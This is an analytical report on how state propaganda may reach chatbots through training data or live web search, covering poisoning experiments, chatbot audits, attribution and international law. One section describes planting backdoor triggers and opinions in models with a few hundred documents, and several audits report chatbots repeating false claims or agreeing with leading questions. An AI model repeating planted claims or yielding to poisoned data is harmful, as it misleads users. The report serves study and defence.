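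When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons. The figure would have been about 50% if the training had made no difference. Other state-controlled news had a smaller effect, and random web text had the smallest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

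The figure of 6,400 is easy to misuse because those articles were the only text the model was trained on during that stage, whereas 6,400 documents would be 0.0002% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. The articles also came last in training, when new text tends to have more influence. To save money, the team adjusted a small set of added weights, which is another difference from ordinary pretraining. Waight and colleagues describe the result as a plausible mechanism and don't claim to have measured what happens inside a commercial model.

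The researchers tested commercial models indirectly. If state media shape what a model learns in Chinese, its answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time when it was not. In a further test of four commercial models, Claude Opus judged the answers of the two Claude models and GPT-4o judged the answers of the two GPT models, so each also judged its own. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable between 69% and 88% of the time. A fifth study found the same pattern with real users' questions.

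The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. The trend did not appear when models were asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so a tendency to give politer answers in some languages does not fully explain it.

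The differences between languages could have other causes. People who write in Chinese may think better of China for reasons unrelated to Publicity Department scripts, censorship removes criticism, and developers may fine-tune their models less thoroughly in some languages. The third study helps address the first explanation, because scripted news moved the model further than ordinary Chinese text did. Waight and colleagues concede that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" and rely on the combined evidence.

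The combined evidence is persuasive, and the main pattern held when the team repeated the language comparisons on newer models. But it concerns a government that dominates publishing in its own language over many years. A few hundred covert sites in other people's languages are much less able to influence a model. The team's small side study of countries' vaccine schedules suggests that public health agencies influence models in the same way. Official text can change a model's answers even when nobody has done anything improper.

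### A hidden trigger is not a political belief

Reports on propaganda often cite a much more alarming number from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which showed that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a model. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. In this study, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

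The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). A hundred documents failed to plant the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models' training data, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Before this, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison.

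Souly and colleagues write that they explored "a narrow subset of backdoors", that other behaviours may need more data, and that they did not check whether the backdoor survives realistic fine-tuning. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, while the Llama model in DFRLab's own audit has 405 billion. Yet DFRLab, in an article about Russian propaganda, cites the study as proof that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large and highly capable models. A reader will naturally take this to mean that 250 Pravda articles could change what a chatbot says about Ukraine, which the study did not test.

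Planting a trigger differs from planting a belief mainly in how much other text competes with the planted documents. A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so the model learns what should follow it only from those documents. More clean text doesn't contradict them, which is presumably why the size of the corpus mattered so little. But a planted belief about the war in Ukraine competes with an enormous amount of other writing on the subject.

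The two also have different uses. A secret phrase that triggers gibberish could serve sabotage, but it persuades nobody, because ordinary users never type it. A propagandist needs to change how the model answers ordinary questions, however people phrase them.

Graf and colleagues came closer to testing beliefs. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured which company the models then preferred. When the planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 11, 19 and 19 percentage points respectively. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the effect to 2 to 3 points, which may be due to chance because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of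 the effect after fine-tuning when planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens.

Their results also complicate the contrast between triggers and beliefs. The models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amount of planted text each one received can be calculated. When planted text made up 0.01% of the training data, the smallest model received about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preference moved by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, a model eleven times larger received about 280,000, and its preference moved by 11.1 points. The share differed tenfold, but the amount of planted text and the effect were nearly the same. Other pairs of models fit this pattern less closely, but the amount of planted text seems to matter at least as much as its share.

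Perhaps this is because few people have strong views on Boeing and Airbus, or at least few write them down in a form that answers the test questions. The models trained on clean text were close to evenly split. An invented story about an obscure subject would be similar, falling between a trigger phrase that nobody else uses and a famous dispute that everybody writes about. If a flooding campaign can change a model through training, it will probably do so first on subjects like these.

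Planted triggers seem easier to get into a model than planted opinions, but they may also be easier to remove. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this erased gibberish triggers but kept about two thirds of the planted opinions, since a faithful rewrite preserves the opinion.

None of these experiments used text from the Pravda network. The direct test would be to train two versions of the same model, one with the Pravda pages and one without, and ask both the same questions. This would be extremely expensive at commercial scale. A small version is feasible with an open corpus such as Olmo 3's, although someone would first have to add crawls from 2025. A result from a small model also might not hold for a large one.

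## Separating the effects of training from those of live web search

Most public accusations that chatbots spread Russian propaganda are based on a much simpler test than these experiments. Someone asks a finished chatbot about a false story and records whether it repeats the story or links to a propaganda site. This shows what users may see, but it rarely shows why the chatbot gave that answer, because the chatbot may have found the material through a web search just before answering.

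### How to tell the two apart

The most direct method is to ask the chatbot the same question many times with web search on and many times with it off. If a false claim appears only when search is on, the chatbot was finding it online. If the claim still appears with search off, it came from the model's weights or from the question itself. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and may accept a false premise that is absent from their training data, so the assessor should also ask about invented claims that nobody has published.

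The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models without web access. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, it asked them 75 questions in three languages about 14 propaganda narratives. Anthropic's models scored best, and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. The examiner was also an Anthropic model, though disinformation experts validated it. With search off, the differences must come from the models, but they don't show that Mistral's training data contained more propaganda. Mistral may have done less to train its models to resist leading questions.

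If search stays on, the assessor can log what the chatbot retrieves. The links in an answer may not show everything it retrieved. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so an answer without links may still come from a search. Links don't prove retrieval either, because a model can write a web address from memory, as DFRLab's raw Llama model did.

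The date of a false story can rule out training as the reason an AI tool repeats it. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published on 2 November, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated the video's falsehoods. Pretraining takes far longer than two weeks, so the tools almost certainly found the story through live web search. But a story from before a model's training cutoff, the date on which its training data ends, could have come from either training or search.

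Memorisation tests on raw models also rule out search, but few large raw models are public.

### NewsGuard's 33% and the Harvard study's 5%

The best-known audit, NewsGuard's from March 2025, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of cases, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in the rest. The stories dated from April 2022 to February 2025, and a chatbot that repeated a February 2025 story in March could hardly have learned it in pretraining.

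NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious, because it sells data on false claims and unreliable sites and AI companies are potential customers. It also chose the questions and did not publish the full set. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post, relays a Swiss newspaper's finding that NewsGuard had worded its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood. The 33.5% figure is therefore better evidence of how chatbots handle difficult questions than of what ordinary users see.

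In a study published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in October 2025, Alyukov and colleagues tested NewsGuard's claim by putting 13 yes-or-no questions in English to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five concerned details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. They repeated the questions in Manchester and Bern and collected 416 answers, of which only 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), and four of those answers used the links to support a false claim.

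None of the questions on widely debunked claims produced a Pravda link. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids are more likely than grooming to have caused the links that did appear. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because text planted in training data should also have its greatest effect on obscure subjects, so both explanations predict the same pattern. The study could also hardly have detected an effect of training. The researchers let the chatbots decide when to search and asked for a list of links with every answer, which encourages searching. The two Pravda articles behind their most specific questions were only about five and ten weeks old, probably too recent to be in the training data.

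Their appendix contains better evidence for retrieval. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links and ChatGPT produced none, although the version of Copilot they tested also used GPT-4o. Anything GPT-4o had learned in pretraining should have affected both. Microsoft may have modified the model, but a difference in how the two products search seems a more likely explanation.

Gemini never linked to a Pravda site, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim. It may have learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere or just agreed with the question. The study can't show which, and a count of Pravda links would have missed all 14 answers.

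Data voids and manipulation can also coexist. A void explains why a chatbot used a Pravda page, but not why somebody published the page. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not the mainstream media have covered the subject. But an operator who publishes this indiscriminately will fill many voids without choosing them. NewsGuard's own McKenzie Sadeghi has since described the problem as one of voids in *AI and Data Voids* (2025).

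### Questions built from propaganda

Two audits from 2026 took their questions directly from propaganda. The first appears in *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine, which the British think tank Demos published in July. It concerns the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company. The US and the EU have both sanctioned the group.

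Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the team picked 50 claims from ten of the group's articles, including one that Ukraine puts the corpses of its soldiers into meat products. The researchers asked five models about these claims in English, German and French, and collected 3,000 answers. In 16.6% of the answers, the model endorsed the group's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without warning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim. OpenAI objected that the team had tested a since-retired model available only to developers. That is a fair point about what ordinary users see, but it doesn't explain why the model gave those answers.

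*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) describes the technique as poisoning what chatbots retrieve, "without touching the model at all", and Demos doesn't accuse anyone of changing a model. A critic, flyingpenguin, raises the possibility of training, objecting that the test can't distinguish retrieved text from text learned in training. Retrieval is the likelier route because the answers cited the group's material through 437 different links, but only a retrieval log or a run with search off would show which it was.

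Miller also reports that 98% of the group's pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin replies that a standard WordPress plugin adds the setting that allows this, and that Demos's own website has it. The setting is common on ordinary news sites, so it is weak evidence of intent.

For the second audit, in October 2026, GDI based its questions on data voids, here claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. In one answer, Mistral said Russia had taken it. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Under GDI's definition, both answers repeat the claim.

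Mistral was also inconsistent, with its eight answers about Volnoye ranging from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. If GDI asked every question eight times, its 128 answers per model cover only 16 claims.

GDI then blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results. The sites had appeared for 30 of 34 answers and now appeared for only one. Claude still agreed with the claims about as often as before. The sample is too small to show a difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that a retrieved page caused the answer. Claude could have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or taken them from the questions.

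### The Latvian election study

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, conducted by far the largest of these audits. They asked about an election instead of starting from false stories. Latvia elected its parliament on 3 October 2026, as European Forum for Democracy and Solidarity's *Elections on the frontline of hybrid war* (2026) records. The researchers analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results. They counted how many answers cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences:

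| Language of the answer | Answers citing such a source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

Answers in Russian were thus almost nine times as likely as answers in Latvian to cite such a source. Re:Baltica's earlier *Experiment* (2025) had pointed to a problem but was far too small to measure it. Journalists put four questions containing Kremlin messages to five chatbots, and four of the five cited Russian-funded or pro-Kremlin sources.

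Data voids explain little of the Latvian result, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where the assistants presumably had other sources to cite. The assistants mostly cited overt Russian state media and institutions rather than the Pravda network, and rarely told users that a source belonged to a state.

A comparison with Sweden's 2026 election helps separate the effect of language from that of country. There, 20.9% of the Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources. Sweden differs from Latvia in many ways, but this suggests that asking in Russian accounts for a good part of the Latvian figure. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the higher rate in Latvia to its Russian-language media, which reflect Russia's long effort to influence Russian speakers abroad.

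The amount of state media online probably doesn't explain the Latvian study's result. In the web crawls that Li and colleagues studied, state media from all countries made up about 1% of the Russian-language pages. That figure isn't directly comparable with the Latvian one, because one answer can cite several pages and the Latvian study also counted institutions and outlets under a state's influence. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the assistants' search systems favour these sources, perhaps because the sources publish a lot of news and rank well.

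The share of answers citing hostile-state sources did not rise before the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern came more from the assistants' retrieval practices than from coordinated interference. The lack of a rise is good evidence against a late campaign to flood search results, but weaker evidence against a slow one, since a state that has run Russian-language outlets for years doesn't need a surge in September. It also provides almost no evidence about training, because text planted shortly before an election would reach the models' training data only after the vote.

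The finding may not hold for other countries. Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026) reports that Jānis Sārts, who heads the Riga centre, has said Russia's information operations now focus on larger allies. The fake Talarico video, which appeared the day after early voting began in Texas, does look like an operation timed for an election.

The 34.6% figure measures exposure to hostile-state sources, not the share of answers containing propaganda. The answers were generally factual. An assistant can reasonably cite the Russian foreign ministry for the ministry's own position, though it should identify the website as the ministry's.

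Training might still have contributed to these results. In many systems the model writes the search query and chooses which results to use, so its training could affect which outlets it treats as ordinary news. The substantial differences among the four assistants would fit this explanation, but the assistants may also rely on different search systems, and citations alone aren't enough to separate the effects of training from those of search.

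### Why the audits disagree

The headline figures range from 4% to 71%, mainly because some audits counted links to a type of source and others counted answers that repeated a claim. A sixth audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), tested four chatbots and found sources attributed to the Russian state in 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine. It was done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank.

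The last column of this table shows, where possible, how many answers presented a false claim as true. For GDI, this figure is the share of answers that repeated a claim multiplied by the share of those that presented it as fact.

| Audit | Headline figure | What it counted | Presented as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 33.5% | Answers repeating a false story | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 5% | Answers confirming a false claim | 5% |
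| Maristany de las Casas | 18% | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources | Not measured |
| Miller and colleagues | 16.6% | Answers endorsing a claim or treating it as legitimate | At most 16.6% |
| GDI | 70% and 71% | Answers repeating a claim, even with a warning | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 4.0% to 34.6% | Answers citing hostile-state sources | No figure; generally factual |

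On this measure, the range narrows to 5–34%. NewsGuard's figure may be too high for the column, since Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Nobody outside the company can check this without its coding rules.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions. Maristany de las Casas deliberately varied the wording. Answers cited Russian state-attributed sources 11% of the time when the question was neutral, 18% when it had a pro-Russian slant, and 24% when it demanded evidence for a fixed pro-Russian opinion. The topic also mattered. Nearly a quarter of answers about Ukraine's military recruitment cited such sources, but far fewer answers about refugees did. Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network. Alyukov and colleagues found more because they copied several questions from obscure Pravda stories.

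Maristany de las Casas found that language made little difference, whereas in Latvia it made a large one. The results differ because the first audit used English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, while the large effect in Latvia appeared in Russian. In a smaller study reported by Euronews (2026), Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions and also found that language affected how often the answers contained propaganda.

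### What an accusation about training data has to prove

None of these six audits shows that a model learned propaganda in training. They show only that chatbots cited or repeated a state's material. If the state were accused of manipulating the training data, it could respond with a log showing that the chatbot found the material through a live web search. Maristany de las Casas writes that the available data make it impossible to assess whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

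The same covertly published page may reach a chatbot through search this month and through training next year. An accuser who alleges manipulation through training needs evidence from the training corpus, a memorisation test or a training experiment. A more careful accusation would refer to manipulating the answers of AI systems, which covers both routes if the rule in question is broad enough.

Evidence of retrieval is also easy to lose. Search results change daily, Mistral's answers varied from one attempt to the next, and OpenAI has retired the model that Demos tested. An investigator should therefore save the full answers and the pages retrieved, and record the model's version, the date and whether search was on.

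A state that breaks into a supplier's servers and rewrites articles has altered training data, even if no chatbot ever repeats them. Intrusion therefore needs a different kind of proof, found in the supplier's access logs and backup copies.

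## Attributing the manipulation to a state

To hold a state responsible for what a chatbot says, an accuser has to connect the planted text to an operator, the operator to the state, and the text to the model's answer. If each connection is 80% likely and the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 51%. For the Pravda network, investigators have good evidence of who built the sites, weak evidence of who ordered them, and no public evidence that the sites changed a model through training.

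### From the text to the operator

The first evidence against TigerWeb comes from old versions of the portals. VIGINUM found that they carried Shevchenko's email address and the company's logo, with the words "development and technical support" beside the logo. On TigerWeb's own website, the name Luhansk linked to a page whose address contained "lugansk-news.ru", one of the sites for occupied Ukraine. The company later removed the logo and email address from the portals but still displays its logo on commercial clients' sites. VIGINUM suspects it wanted to hide its news work.

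The Western-language Pravda sites have no such marks. They can be linked to TigerWeb because VIGINUM found that all 193 sites belong to one digital infrastructure.

Shared infrastructure can be misleading evidence. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the website of Prigozhin's fake human rights foundation, which shares an IP address, the number that identifies a server, with about 1,700 other sites. Gizmodo's *Russia Is ‘Grooming’ Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* reports that TigerWeb shares an IP address with propaganda sites, but not how many other sites use it. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced RT's mirror sites, it counted a domain only if at least two technical signs matched. A shared Google Analytics number is stronger evidence of a link than a shared server, because it means one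 account collects the visitor data for several sites.

The TigerWeb evidence would pass a test of this kind. It shows who built and maintained the sites but not who decided what they would publish. DFRLab found a review of TigerWeb, posted in the name of crimea-news.com, whose writer says, "I ordered the creation of a news aggregator of Crimea". If the review is genuine, someone else commissioned at least that site, though companies sometimes write their own reviews. But Shevchenko was running news portals before TigerWeb existed. His personal account on VK, a Russian social network, followed crimea-news.com and no other site in the network, which suggests that his interest in the site went beyond a contractor's.

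Copying makes the origin of material harder to trace. Aksyonova reports for the Ukrainian outlet Detector Media that the Pravda network's copies of RT articles keep the author's name and often link to RT. According to DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, a single Telegram channel was the primary source for most of the network's articles. Channel 24, a Ukrainian broadcaster, reports on an investigation that found more than 500 cases of outlets in ten EU countries reusing material from Russian state media and the Pravda sites.

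Deduplication can then remove the copy needed for attribution. If only the most recent copy survives, as in Olmo 3, it might come from a German blog that took the article from a Pravda site, which had taken it from RT. An investigator who found it in the corpus would have the blog's address but nothing linking the text to TigerWeb. Dated archive copies can sometimes show the order in which the sites published the article, but not whether the blogger was working with the operators or simply liked it.

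An intrusion would probably be easier to trace. Smith and colleagues note that hackers tend to use distinctive tools, whereas many influence operations look alike.

### From the operator to the state

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on this in its Articles on State Responsibility, adopted in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them. A compilation published by the United Nations prints them with the official commentary and later court decisions. Four routes matter here:

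- A state answers for its own organs, such as ministries, armed forces and regional authorities (Article 4). This holds even if officials exceed their orders, provided they act in an official capacity (Article 7).
- It answers for a company or other body that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when the body is using that authority (Article 5). A private firm guarding prisoners is one example.
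- It answers for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8).
- It answers for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own (Article 11).

Covert operations usually raise Article 8, and the leading case on control is Nicaragua's claim against the United States over the contras. The United States had financed, trained and equipped these rebels in the 1980s and helped them choose targets. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses in general. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

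In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test for organised groups, called "overall control". Under this test, a state that helps to plan and supervise a group's activities is responsible for them even if it did not order each one. The ICJ rejected the test in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, because a state is responsible only for its own conduct. Bayer (2025), in *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations*, reports sustained criticism that the strict test lets states avoid responsibility by acting through private groups, but concludes that the strict test remains the most widely accepted statement of the law.

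The ICJ also held that an accuser must prove instructions or effective control for each operation in which a violation occurred. It is unclear what counts as one operation when software republishes millions of articles. If each false story is an operation, proof will almost never be possible, because nobody chose the stories one by one. It seems more sensible to treat running the network as the operation, since the volume of articles is what might affect a model. But the court rejected a similar argument from Bosnia, which said that control should be assessed over the whole campaign because genocide consists of many acts.

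#### A contractor

TigerWeb is a private company, so its conduct counts as Russia's only if a state body instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or if the company depends so completely on the state that a court can treat it as a state organ. TigerWeb builds websites for businesses in catering, sport, medicine and transport, which suggests it does not depend completely on the state.

A contract would be the best evidence. If a ministry, even a regional one in Crimea, had ordered the network, the order would probably satisfy Article 8 without proof of day-to-day control. VIGINUM found only connections. In 2015 and 2016 Shevchenko worked for an enterprise under Crimea's information ministry, and in 2020 the minister handed out the prizes at a contest in which he came second in the region. These connections don't show that any official gave him orders.

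VIGINUM also compared the network with Inforos, a group of sites that the United States says Russian military intelligence runs. Both networks almost stopped creating sites at the end of 2013 and resumed about five years later. VIGINUM does not treat this as proof of a link, and suggests that TigerWeb paused because Shevchenko had taken a job and was then setting up the company.

Even a contract might not be enough, because the instructions have to relate to the conduct that broke the law. Suppose a ministry paid only for local news about Crimea, and TigerWeb added foreign-language sites for AI crawlers on its own initiative. According to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that a private contractor will carry them out unlawfully.

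#### A volunteer

Someone who rewrites Wikipedia articles out of conviction does not act for a state, even if the edits are useful to it. But calling people "volunteers" does not rule out attribution. The commentary gives the example of "volunteers" whom a state sends to a neighbouring country, and their conduct counts as the state's. An official who edits Wikipedia under a false name acts as a state organ if the editing is part of the job, but not if it is a hobby pursued at home.

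Payment alone doesn't make a volunteer an agent of the state. If Russian military intelligence did pay for the servers behind Storm-1516, the operation linked to Dougan, its role would resemble American support for the contras, and an accuser would still need evidence that the agency gave instructions or controlled the operation.

A state can also make a volunteer's conduct its own afterwards. Iran did so in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran and decided to prolong it. Praise is not enough, so a Russian official would not make Russia responsible for Dougan's websites by congratulating him on his speech. Bayer calls it "exceedingly rare" for a state to acknowledge conduct as its own in this way.

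#### A state broadcaster

The Russian state openly owns RT, but that does not legally make everything RT publishes an act of the state. The commentary treats state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they exercise governmental authority or the state uses its control to achieve a particular result. Publishing news is not obviously an exercise of governmental authority, since private companies do it too.

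An accuser would therefore look for evidence that the government ordered the coverage. The Chinese articles that Waight and colleagues studied would be an easier case, because the state had scripted them. There is also some precedent for holding a state responsible for its broadcaster. In *Hertzberg v. Finland* (1982), which the commentary cites, the UN Human Rights Committee held Finland responsible for its national broadcasting company under a human rights treaty.

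#### When "state-linked" is not enough

Public reports often use looser categories than these. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of state involvement that runs from operations a state ignores to those its own staff carry out. The scale also includes "state-shaped" operations, which involve some informal coordination with officials, and "state-coordinated" ones, which receive technical or tactical help. They assess with high confidence that one campaign about corruption in Ukraine falls between state-shaped and state-coordinated.

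That is a serious finding, but the state's help would probably fail the effective control test, because the contras received at least as much. The law can also be stricter than the scale. Smith and colleagues put rogue officials who act without their government's approval in a separate category, whereas Article 7 makes the state responsible for what those officials do in an official capacity.

### From the text to the model's answer

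Suppose a chatbot repeats a false story in 40% of its answers. To find out how much of this is due to planted pages, the developer would have to retrain the model without them. If the retrained model repeated the story in 25% of its answers, the planted pages would account for 15 percentage points. Outsiders can measure the 40% but not the 25%, because that requires retraining the model.

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to attribution. An accusing government usually cannot inspect the corpus, the filters or the raw model, and memorisation tests show at most that a text was probably in the corpus. Developers have little reason to volunteer a list of training pages, which could also help people suing them over copyright.

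Delay makes attribution even harder. A model can be released more than a year after an article in its training data was published. By then, the article's site may have vanished, and other people may have copied, quoted or rebutted the article. The accused state can also blame the developer, who chose to collect the page, let it through the filters and perhaps repeated it several times in training.

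Data-attribution methods are meant to identify the training texts that influenced a model's answer, without retraining the model. The simplest ones search the training data for long passages that also appear in the answer, and the Allen Institute offers such a tool for its Olmo models. A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but not that the model learned it from that page. The search also misses paraphrases, which is a serious weakness when investigating whether a model has learned a claim rather than its exact wording.

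Other methods estimate a document's influence by calculating how training on it would have shifted the model's weights, and whether that shift made the answer more likely. These methods can detect paraphrases, but they require both the weights and the documents, so in 2026 only the developer can run them properly on a closed commercial model. The result is also approximate. Removing one page from billions changes almost nothing, the effects of many pages don't simply add up, and later fine-tuning may hide or reverse what the model learned from them.

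Copying creates a problem that even full access would not solve. Suppose that RT and the Pravda network each contribute 50 pages with the same false story, and the developer retrains the model in every combination:

| Pages in the corpus | Answers repeating the story |
|---|---|
| Both sets | 40% |
| RT only | 37% |
| Pravda only | 37% |
| Neither | 5% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible if 50 pages are enough to teach a model an obscure claim. Each publisher could say that removing its pages alone would have made a difference of only three points, although the two sets together account for 35. Attributing both sets to the same state would solve this problem, but the accuser can't do that if one set comes from independent bloggers.

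Retrieval gives the accuser a much shorter chain to prove, because blocking a page and asking again costs almost nothing compared with retraining.

### How much proof each response needs

How much of this an accuser has to prove depends on what the accusation is for.

| Response | What the accuser must show | How certain | Must the model have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Whatever the statement alleges | No fixed legal standard | Only if the statement says so |
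| Sanctions | That the listed person or company meets the criteria | Enough to survive a court challenge | Usually not |
| Criminal conviction | A defendant's conduct and state of mind | Beyond reasonable doubt, or the national equivalent | Depends on the offence |
| Claim between states | A breach attributable to the accused state | Strict, especially for grave charges | Only if the breach or the compensation depends on it |

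Publicly naming a state is the easiest, but the accusation is still supposed to rest on evidence. In 2015 a UN group of government experts on cyber security wrote that accusations that states organised wrongful acts "should be substantiated", and a later group repeated this in 2021. The 2015 report added that showing an activity came from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. Neither statement sets a standard of proof, and Britain and the United States maintain that they have no legal duty to publish their evidence. VIGINUM did publish archived copies of the pages it relied on, and DFRLab confirmed the connection to TigerWeb.

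A published confidence level of "high" can mean as little as 60%, the threshold on two of the scales that Smith and colleagues compare. That may be enough to justify a warning to the public, but it is far too low for a criminal conviction.

Sanctions can target a company without proof that a state controlled each of its operations. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that the EU sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in 2025. According to the entry on OpenSanctions, a public database, the EU listed TigerWeb because it "operates" the Pravda network, which is a stronger claim than VIGINUM's suspicion that TigerWeb was serving an unknown operator.

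In a criminal case, prosecutors must identify a person rather than a network, and they usually need evidence of what that person knew or intended. Evidence from intelligence services may be unusable if they refuse to reveal their sources. Smith and colleagues consider financial records among the strongest evidence of who controls an operation, but private researchers can rarely get them. Police often can, if the bank is in a country that cooperates.

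For claims between states, the Articles leave questions of proof to the courts. In the Nicaragua case, Judge Ago wanted "unchallengeable proof" that the United States had specifically instructed contras to commit the abuses. Attribution also matters outside court because, as Bayer points out, a state that takes countermeasures without being able to attribute the original act breaks international law itself.

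Bayer's example of failed attribution is Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which new TikTok accounts promoted a little-known candidate in synchronised waves. There was no direct evidence of a link to a state and no clear chain of command, so Romania could not have attributed the campaign under Article 8. Its Constitutional Court was still able to annul the election, because a national court ruling on an election does not have to establish another state's responsibility under international law.

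## Applying international law and the UN norms for cyberspace

Even if an operation is clearly attributable to a state, it is unlawful only if it breaks a rule of international law. There is no treaty on tampering with training data, so lawyers start with two older rules of customary international law, the ban on intervening in another state's affairs and the duty to respect its sovereignty, and ask how far they apply.

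Governments have helped by publishing their own interpretations of these rules. According to the EEAS, more than 100 states had done so individually or collectively by July 2026, but two joint papers, from the African Union's 55 members and the EU's 27, cover more than 80 of them.

### A matter the state may decide for itself

The Nicaragua judgment of 1986, which set the effective control test for attribution, also set the two conditions for prohibited intervention. First, the intervention must concern a matter that the target state may decide freely, which the court said includes its political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. Second, the intervening state must use "methods of coercion" with regard to that decision.

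Planted text often meets the first condition, because much of it is about wars, elections and alliances. But a private company, not a government, decides what its chatbot says, so an accuser has to identify the public decision that the chatbot's answers might influence. If a state plants articles to weaken French support for Ukraine, the matter at issue is French foreign policy, even if the chatbot is American. The injured state may therefore not be the one where the developer keeps its servers.

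### Two readings of coercion

States agree that intervention requires coercion, but several say that the definition of coercion is still unsettled. On the narrow reading, coercion means forcing a state to act, or not to act, against its will. On the wider reading, taking away a state's control over a matter is enough, even if nobody can name a decision the state was forced into. If hackers disrupted lending and insurance across a country without making any demand, the wider reading would clearly cover it, but whether the narrow one did would be debatable.

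Cyber Law Toolkit's *Prohibition of intervention* collects the governments' own words, and these positions show the range:

| State | What coercion means | How it treats disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (2019) | Compelling a course of action the state would not choose | Raises election influence on social media without ruling on it |
| Norway (2021) | The same | Persuasion is lawful; leaking hacked documents to alter an election result is not |
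| Austria (2024) | Forcing the state to act, or not act, involuntarily | A large campaign can be unlawful |
| Australia (2020) | Depriving the state of the ability to control, decide or govern | Not mentioned |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Depriving the state of its freedom of control | Not mentioned |
| New Zealand (2020) | Intending to deprive the state of control, even by subtle means | A long campaign against public health efforts in a pandemic might be unlawful |
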